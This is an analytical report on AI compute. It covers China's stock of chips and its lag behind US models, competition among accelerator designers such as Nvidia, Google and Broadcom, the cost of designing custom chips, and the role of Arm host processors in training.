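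Of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 900,000 come from Chinese-designed chips, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling, and about a million from chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The first two figures are based largely on company reports and sales data, and the last two on simulations that depend heavily on their assumptions. News of one plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A second ChinaTalk study, based on the computing that Chinese models would need, also estimated a total of about 2.8 million.

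A Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, provides another rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million chips inside China. The speech put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed but not memory, software or reliability, so 2.8 million of them are probably less useful in China than in the United States. For example, Nvidia does not service smuggled chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of network delays. This objection is weak, because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another and very little with computers in Beijing.

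ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. China would then have about a seventh of the total. Five US cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to work other than frontier AI. The five developers in the table together account for 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the total.

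A large run also needs its chips close together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. At 40% of peak throughput, the 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about a year at Horinger and less than a month at Colossus 2.

### How far behind Chinese models are

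The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when an American model first had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

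On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's comes mostly from newer or private tests. On three familiar mathematics benchmarks, V4 scored 96–97%, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek could choose benchmarks that suited it, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but independent figures are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

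The gap then seems to have narrowed. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 with Artificial Analysis, according to the programmer Simon Willison, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 but behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. In November, however, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 with Artificial Analysis.

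Newspapers often report the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage of benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Such figures are hard to interpret because a three-point gap on an easy test, where all models score highly, can hide a large difference in ability.

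The gap is still wide in some fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

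The Decoder notes that the British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's average for such models since January 2026 is four months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of China's lag in 2026. These tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and American companies may be developing better ones.

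### How much of the gap chips explain

At the end of 2025, the developers with the most computing power tended to have the best models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI led Epoch's index with 154 and 152, followed by Anthropic with 150 and xAI with 147. Meta was the exception, because it had considerably more computing power than xAI but its Llama 4 models of 2025 were well behind the leaders. A good model might also be the reason a company has more chips, since it makes raising money for them easier.

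Scaling laws help explain how a developer can stay close to its rivals with much less computing. In their usual form, a model's error in predicting text is E + k/Cᵃ, where C is the computing used to train it and E is the error that no model can avoid. In DeepMind's 2022 measurements, a works out at roughly 0.15, so ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the avoidable error. A developer with a sixth of its rival's computing would have about 30% more avoidable error.

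The lag in months depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose that training computing grows fivefold a year and that better methods make each FLOP go four times as far, which was Amodei's guess. The frontier then advances by a factor of 20 a year. If a follower has the same methods and growth but r times less computing, it reaches each level later by

t = ln r / ln 20 years

China's chip total is about a sixth of everyone else's, which implies a lag of seven months. OpenAI's R&D budget was 23 times Z.ai's, which implies a lag of almost 13 months. The real gap is four to eight months, near or below the bottom of this range. The difference in chips can therefore explain a gap of about this size, but the best Chinese developers seem to do somewhat better than their chips alone would predict.

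The same formula suggests that tighter controls would gain less time than their supporters hope. With Rhodium Group's ratios for 2027, it gives a lag of about eight months under the looser US policy (a ratio of 7) and ten under the tighter one (a ratio of 12). The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would have to come largely from something else, such as stopping distillation. The formula could underestimate the effect of controls if progress slows, because each multiple of computing would then be worth more time. It could also fail if American companies use their extra chips to run AI systems that do research, and keep the discoveries secret.

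Chinese developers regard chips as a problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reported in November 2026. With one release a year instead of two, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If the longer wait did not make each model better, Moonshot would fall about three months further behind.

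### Better methods and other people's models

Better methods can substitute for chips. In experiments published in 2026, Moonshot changed how each layer of a model uses the output of earlier layers, and matched a standard design with 20% less computing for training. Several such improvements together can save a great deal of computing. But anyone can copy published methods, and a rival that does so with six times as many chips still has six times as much effective computing. To narrow the gap, a developer with fewer chips needs methods that the leader lacks or is slow to adopt.

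Followers can also save on experiments, because they can skip much of the search once the leaders have shown that an approach works. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D computing on final training runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject the idea.

Distillation goes further, because a stronger model's answers contain some of what it learned through expensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

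The most serious accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects praised Moonshot for competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". A week after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable on a large scale and had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Kratsios is right, K3 is poor evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without the best chips.

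K3's uneven results fit the accusation that Moonshot copied American models' answers. K3 was much weaker on cyberattacks than on general tests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company that copied their answers would learn little about the subject. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training K3 for cyberattacks.

Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is better for catching up than for overtaking. The stronger model's owner can make distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed the date partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, one of The Business Times' sources said, and the new US limits on overseas computing could delay the model until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which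 has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times as large because of its design.

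## Does competition among AI chip designers widen access?

Nvidia now has serious competitors. Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators that developers use for large models, and OpenAI and Meta have ordered chips of their own. More designs could lower prices and give a second supplier to laboratories that cannot get enough chips from Nvidia. But the new chips need the same factories and memory as Nvidia's, and a new design costs so much that competition might not widen access for most developers.

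### How big Nvidia's rivals are

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit speeds, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Chip designers rarely disclose how many accelerators they ship. Epoch AI therefore uses a different method for each of them:

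| Designer | Accelerator | How Epoch estimates the number |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Divides reported revenue by estimated prices |
| Google | TPU | Works out Google's payments to Broadcom, then divides by a price built up from production costs |
| Amazon | Trainium | Starts from Amazon's own figure for one generation and adds evidence from data centres and analysts |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Divides reported revenue by estimated prices |
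| Huawei | Ascend | Combines outside analysts' estimates |

Epoch's figures are least certain for Amazon and most certain for Nvidia, because Nvidia's can be checked against totals from Jensen Huang. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

Google's supply of AI chips is growing fast. Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that they had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Nvidia sold perhaps 1.3 million H100-equivalents in all of 2023, judging by its revenue and prices at the time.

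Nvidia's lead in revenue is larger. Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion from AI chips in roughly the same months, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Both figures include networking, and Broadcom's includes chips for customers other than Google. We can't compile a full table of revenue shares because Amazon rents out its chips instead of selling them and AMD combines revenue from accelerators and host processors.

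Price explains part of the difference. If all of Broadcom's $21.7 billion had come from TPUs, 2 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $11,000 each, so Google probably pays less than that. Epoch puts Nvidia's GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, or $15,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent. This comparison slightly overstates Google's advantage because it leaves out Google's own design costs and uses a 2025 Nvidia product, and Rubin probably offers more computing power per dollar.

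### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Nvidia's CUDA software includes routines that its engineers have tuned for the operations AI models use. Most researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls these routines. PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips and on TPUs, but a new kind of model layer may run slowly there until someone writes a fast routine for it. Writing one takes the same effort whether it will run on 50 chips or 500,000. A large laboratory can easily justify that effort, while a small one usually stays with Nvidia.

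Anthropic divides its work among Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, but the software it uses to do this took "years of significant investment" to build, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Fast links between chips are another advantage for Nvidia, though not over Google. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs at full NVLink speed in an NVL72 rack, while Google can connect 9,216 TPUs in one "superpod", according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. Unlike the GPUs in a rack, most TPUs in a superpod have to pass data through their neighbours. AMD is further behind. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Oracle planned to install its first Helios racks, AMD's competitor to the NVL72, in the third quarter of 2026, starting with 50,000 MI450 chips.

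Complete racks also save the buyer a lot of engineering. A customer that buys an NVL72 gets processors, links, cooling and software that Nvidia has tested together. A start-up with a fast chip has to provide all of this as well, or find a customer willing to do the engineering.

Rivals may find Nvidia's advance orders hardest to match. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The products Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to produce, so these orders would cover more than three years of production at that rate. They help Nvidia secure factory space and memory before a smaller designer knows how many chips it can sell.

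### How a company gets a chip of its own

To design a custom accelerator, engineers first study which calculations in the customer's models take the most time. They then decide how large to make the circuits that multiply matrices, how much memory to put beside them and how the chips will exchange data. They test these choices in simulation, write a detailed description of the circuits and check it for errors, which are expensive to fix once the chip is made.

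In the next stage, physical design, engineers decide where billions of transistors and their wiring will go. Google leaves this stage to Broadcom, which also places the orders with TSMC. Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Customers choose these partners partly because they already have circuits and packaging methods that would take years to develop. *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Broadcom can build packages with more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 stacks of memory, compared with about 2,500 square millimetres of silicon by the usual method.

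TSMC then makes a first batch for testing. If the chip has a serious fault, engineers must correct the design and wait months for another batch. Once the chip works, TSMC produces wafers in volume, at about $20,000 for each 3-nanometre wafer, and packages the processors with their memory. Packaging starts roughly eight weeks before a finished chip ships. Meanwhile, the customer's programmers write the compiler, which translates models into the chip's instructions, and other engineers design the servers.

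OpenAI's first chip took a little under two and a half years from the start of its work with Broadcom to shipping. The two companies had already worked together for 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025. In June 2026, Broadcom said that it had delivered silicon and would deploy 1.3 gigawatts' worth in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping the chip by September.

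People in the industry told Reuters in February 2025 that designing one version of such a chip could cost $500 million, or $1 billion with software and surrounding parts. OpenAI's chip team had about 40 people then, not counting Broadcom's engineers.

Designing a chip pays off only at high enough volume. If a design costs $1 billion and saves $10,000 per chip compared with buying from Nvidia, the customer breaks even at 100,000 chips. At Google's current rate of 3.2 million chips a year, the design would add about $300 to the cost of each chip. A laboratory that needs 5,000 chips would pay $200,000 per chip before manufacturing began, and it would need a new design every year or two to keep up.

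Broadcom's customer list reflects this arithmetic. The company makes or will make accelerators for Google, OpenAI, Meta and two companies it did not name. Meta expects to deploy three gigawatts' worth by the end of 2028. Anthropic, Broadcom's other big AI customer, uses Google's design instead of paying for its own.

### Frontier models without Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models, including the one that led Epoch's index at the end of 2025, on TPUs. This is the clearest evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without Nvidia's accelerators. The evidence from Anthropic is less clear because it does not publish which chips trained which Claude model. It uses TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and a cluster of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for it in 2025. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have trained mainly on Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI's first chip is for inference, or running a finished model for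 customers.

Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out from there. In 2025 it decided to sell complete systems, and SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom later named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026 it agreed to provide another five gigawatts of TPU computing from 2027. That October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs too, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

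Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much such access costs. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments total between $542 billion and $567 billion, compared with revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

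Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes how the suppliers help pay for this. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and can cover the rent with up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt. Interest at 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, which would double it in just under eight years. The rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, and some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. The companies blacked out the price of each group of chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic pays much more for a TPU than Google does.

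Anthropic has second and third sources, but Parekh puts its TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion, more than 70% of the total. It has avoided depending on Nvidia partly by relying on Google's design. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based computing through 2029 from SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models.

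Anthropic has started leasing chips for data centres that its partners will run for it, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. This should make it less dependent on the cloud companies, but few other start-ups could do the same.

### Has competition lowered prices?

A chip buyer may get a discount from its supplier just by threatening to switch to a rival. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had deployed any TPUs. But OpenAI is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, and a company that wants 500 GPUs has little leverage to bargain this way.

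Broadcom's lower margin helps explain Google's own saving. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so it charges about four times what its products cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earns 50–65% on TPUs, which means it charges two to three times the production cost. A chip that costs $6,400 to produce, Epoch's estimate for Nvidia's B200, would sell for about $25,000 at Nvidia's margin and $13,000 to $18,000 at Broadcom's. Peddie puts the full cost of owning and running TPUs at 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 server.

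Little of this shows up in Nvidia's results. Its gross margin was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier, even though Google's shipments had grown enormously. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, but its costs are rising. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that these costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

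Rental prices are high too. At the November 2026 price of $7.19 an hour, a B300 costs $63,000 to rent for a year. That is more than the chip's estimated purchase price, and more than the $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU that Apple reportedly paid for complete racks. The rent also has to cover buildings, electricity and idle time, but a cloud company could not recover its costs so quickly if renters had plenty of alternatives.

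### The same factories and memory

Prices are unlikely to fall far while every designer competes for the same scarce parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of chips by the parts in each chip and compared the result with total supply. On these estimates, packaging and memory appear to have held back accelerator production in 2025 more than silicon did.

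Rival chip designers depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia. TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS packaging capacity and about 90% of the most advanced chip production, and only Nvidia's three memory suppliers make high-bandwidth memory in large amounts. Each TPU that TSMC packages leaves less capacity for GPUs. In the short run, a rival mostly changes who gets computing power. It adds to the total only if its chips provide more computing power from the same packaging and memory.

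Over several years, large orders from rivals give suppliers a reason to expand. These are the analysts' figures that Epoch uses for CoWoS:

| End of year | Wafers TSMC can package per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Capacity has grown about sevenfold in three years, but only by around 40% in 2026. Nvidia's orders probably account for most of the expansion, so it is hard to say how much competition added. Memory makers have also gained a stronger position. Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If designers bid against one another for memory, part of what customers save on Nvidia's margin will go to the memory makers.

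The largest cloud companies have gained the most so far. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had more than any other company, thanks to its TPUs. But custom chips can't explain the whole increase, because Oracle designs no accelerator and Meta and Microsoft had made relatively few of their own.

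Nvidia's latest sales point the other way. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue, down from about 69% a year earlier. Sales to everyone else nearly tripled. Nvidia has a strong reason to seek other customers, because its biggest ones are designing replacements for its chips. Some of the new buyers are ordinary companies or specialised clouds that rent to anyone. Others, such as CoreWeave, rent much of their capacity to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so who uses the chips has changed less than who buys them.

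### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip companies also decide who gets computing power by choosing where to invest. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Two months later, it promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, if OpenAI bought six gigawatts' worth of AMD's GPUs and AMD's share price rose enough. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first part of that financing was $35 billion for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project.

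These deals widen access for the companies that get them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pay for such clusters from its own revenue, and rivalry among chip suppliers has probably improved their terms. But a new start-up without such backing will find it harder to catch up. The companies also tend to spend the money on the supplier's own chips, so a fall in demand would hurt Nvidia or Broadcom both as a seller and as an investor.

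Investment does not have to bring control. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A supplier's influence comes mainly from its contracts and delivery dates. Nvidia is also expanding in software. In November 2026 it reported an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share most openly available models. Hugging Face currently supports chips from several companies, and Nvidia's competitors will want to know whether that continues.

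### Nvidia's links in other companies' chips

In May 2025 Nvidia began licensing its fast links to other designers as NVLink Fusion. A cloud company can put its own accelerator in a rack with Nvidia's switches, or connect its own host processor to Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon announced that December that its future Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion.

A designer that uses NVLink Fusion does not have to develop a network and a rack from scratch, which removes one of the largest costs of competing with Nvidia. In return, Nvidia earns money from racks that contain none of its GPUs. At launch, a customer could replace Nvidia's GPU or its CPU, but not both.

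Several of Nvidia's rivals and customers, including AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, support UALink, an open alternative to NVLink whose first specification appeared in April 2025. If UALink hardware works well, designers will be able to combine chips and switches from different companies without Nvidia's permission. Otherwise, NVLink Fusion could make accelerators more varied but leave Nvidia in control of much of the rest of the rack.

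### What smaller developers can get

Smaller developers can rent almost any of these chips, but not in the numbers needed for frontier training. A university with $4 million could buy about one GB300 rack. If the rack's 72 GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed, repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run would take a year and a half, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 440 years. Renting enough B300s for the DeepSeek run would cost about $6.8 million at November's price. A well-funded start-up or a national laboratory could afford that, but very few university departments could.

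Access also depends on location. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Developers in other countries can rent American chips remotely, but they have to compete with much larger customers when capacity is short.

Competition has given academics some free or cheap computing, because Google and Amazon want more people to know how to program their chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends TPUs to researchers who agree to share their results. In November 2024 Amazon promised universities $110 million worth of computing on Trainium. The same sum would rent about 1,750 B300s for a year at $7.19 an hour each. That is enough for serious research, but it is less than 2% of the 100,000-chip cluster in the 10²⁷ FLOP example.

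## Does training depend on Arm processors?

Most of the accelerators that compete with one another for frontier training now have Arm-based host processors in at least some of their servers. The main pairings, many of them from Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026), are:

| Host processor | Who designed its cores | Accelerators it serves |
|---|---|---|
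| Nvidia Grace | Arm | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
| Nvidia Vera | Nvidia | Nvidia's Rubin GPUs |
| Amazon Graviton | Arm | Trainium, in some servers |
| Google Axion | Arm | The newest TPUs |
| Microsoft Cobalt | Arm | Microsoft's Maia |
| Arm AGI CPU | Arm | Meta's next MTIA chips |

This is a recent change. Counterpoint Research estimates that only about a quarter of the host processors in servers with custom accelerators were Arm-based in 2025. Intel and AMD supplied the rest. Google is only now moving its TPUs to Axion hosts, so the Gemini model that led Epoch's index at the end of 2025 probably had x86 hosts. Many of Nvidia's H100 servers also have Intel hosts. Developers have therefore trained frontier models without Arm-based host processors.

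Accelerators do most of the training arithmetic, and their compute units are not generally Arm designs. Even the small control processor built into Nvidia's GPUs uses RISC-V (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*). Arm's influence on training comes from the chips around the accelerators, mainly the host processor.

### What a slow host processor costs

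A GPU can't start a calculation until the host processor sends it instructions. If one GPU's instructions are late, the other GPUs working on the same model soon have to wait too, because they need its results. Chung and colleagues measured the effect on servers that run trained models. When a server had barely more processor cores than GPUs, users waited 1.5 to 7 times as long for the first word of an answer as they did when it had plenty of cores, and some requests failed.

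Adding CPU cores is cheap. Chung and colleagues found a risk of slowdowns below four to eight cores per GPU, and calculated that 16 extra virtual cores would add about 1.5% to the price of a cloud server with eight H100s. Core shortages mostly affect people who share a server, and are rare for jobs that take up whole servers, as frontier training runs do.

Training a language model also needs less work from the host processors than serving one does. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight AMD GPUs and found that only 12.5% of the physical processor cores did any work. They suggest shifting some of the processors' power to the GPUs. AMD funded the study, and one of its employees was an author. The training data was artificial, so the host had less data to prepare than usual.

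Tests with real text support the same conclusion, however. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that language models spent 96–98% of their training time on GPU calculations, even when a single process loaded all the data. Eight H100s training a model with 3 billion parameters read only 358 kilobytes of text a second. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 H100s would need about 4.6 gigabytes a second, which is less than one of the solid-state drives in the test could supply.

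Images need much more preparation. In the same study, the host took so long to prepare three-dimensional medical scans that the GPU was active only 5% of the time with compressed scans and 8% with uncompressed ones. *MinatoLoader* (2025) reports that GPU use averaged 57% on another image task because one slow image could hold up a whole batch. Faster storage doesn't always help. In *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026), GPUs were busy only 10–15% of the time, and copying the data to a local disk made no difference because the processor was still converting it to another format. Frontier developers train on images and video as well as text, but they can do much of this conversion in advance on other machines.

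Reinforcement learning uses ordinary processors (CPUs) more than other stages of training do. When a developer trains a coding agent, each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can edit files and run tests. GPUs generate the model's replies, but its commands usually run on separate CPU servers. If sandboxes are scarce or slow to start, the model completes fewer attempts per hour and has less to learn from.

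*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. At the busiest moment, 11,858 sandboxes were running. Each reserved two virtual cores, for a total of about 24,000, or 55 for each of the 432 GPUs that Amazon used at the peak. The sandboxes spent most of their time waiting for the model's next action.

DeepSeek takes advantage of this waiting. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they request. DeepSeek can therefore run about 380,000 sandboxes on 30,000 cores, almost 13 per core. A developer that is short of host processors can do a lot with the ones it has by sharing them better.

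These services don't depend on Arm either. Amazon designs an Arm processor, Graviton, but the four types of server that Sandman uses all have Intel processors. DeepSeek tested its system on AMD processors. One likely reason is that many of the software projects in such tasks come with programs compiled for x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors use.

### How many host processors a system needs

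Current systems differ a good deal in how much host processing they provide:

| System | Host processors to accelerators | Host cores per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight Nvidia H100s and Intel hosts | 1 to 4 | 14 |
| Server with eight AMD MI300Xs and AMD hosts | 1 to 4 | 24 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (Grace) | 1 to 2 | 36 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1 to 2 | 44 |
| Nvidia GH200 (Grace) | 1 to 1 | 72 |

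TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* puts the typical ratio in today's AI data centres at one host processor for every four to eight GPUs. Arm expects the proportion of host processors to rise because AI agents repeatedly use ordinary software, such as browsers and databases. Its managers think the ratio could approach one to one, according to 郑 in *Arm把战线推向x86腹地*. Arm also forecasts that agents will raise the number of host cores per gigawatt of data centre capacity from 30 million to 120 million.

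Arm published this forecast just as it began to sell host processors itself. TrendForce and Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* forecast similar ratios, but both repeat Arm's figures. They also cite a study by Georgia Tech and Intel in which tools accounted for up to 90.6% of an agent's response time. Intel sells host processors too, and the study was about using agents, not training them.

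The forecast of 120 million cores looks high for a training cluster. At Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks has about 18 million host cores. Arm's air-cooled rack has 8,160 cores, so 120 million would fill 14,700 racks. At the 36 kilowatts per rack in Futurum's analysis, they would draw 530 megawatts, more than half of the gigawatt. A company that runs agents for millions of customers might want that many cores, but a developer training a model would have to give up about half of its accelerators to make room for them, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that many of the cores would sit idle.

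### What a developer would lose by using x86

The best outside test of Arm-based hosts against x86 comes from the hardware benchmarking website Phoronix, which ran Nvidia's Vera CPU on tasks such as compiling code, encoding video and searching databases. Vera was 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. But Nvidia had curated the tests, as Tom's Hardware reported, and none of them involved training a model. Nvidia itself claims that Vera runs sandboxes 1.5 times as fast as an x86 chip, but ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia did not name the chip.

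*Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) found that Grace, Nvidia's previous Arm-based host, ran language models more slowly than Intel and AMD hosts whenever the host was the bottleneck, perhaps partly because its software was less mature. Two x86 chips can also differ as much as Vera and AMD's EPYC did. In *TaxBreak* (2026), a newer Intel host cut the time spent organising the GPU's work by 10–29%. When most host cores are idle during training, a 10% difference between processors will hardly change how long a run takes.

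A bigger loss in switching from Arm to x86 is the fast connection to the GPU. Vera and the Rubin GPUs exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second, so a GPU can use the host's memory when its own is full. An x86 host usually connects over PCIe, and fifth-generation PCIe carries about 0.13 terabytes a second. Vera's faster connection comes from Nvidia's link, not from Arm's instruction set. When Arm launched its AGI CPU, its executives said Arm was considering the link for later versions. Intel agreed in September 2025 to build x86 processors with the same link for Nvidia.

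For now, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack comes only with Vera CPUs. Nvidia also offers Rubin GPUs in groups of eight for x86 servers, but a developer that chose these would have to send more of its traffic over the slower network between servers.

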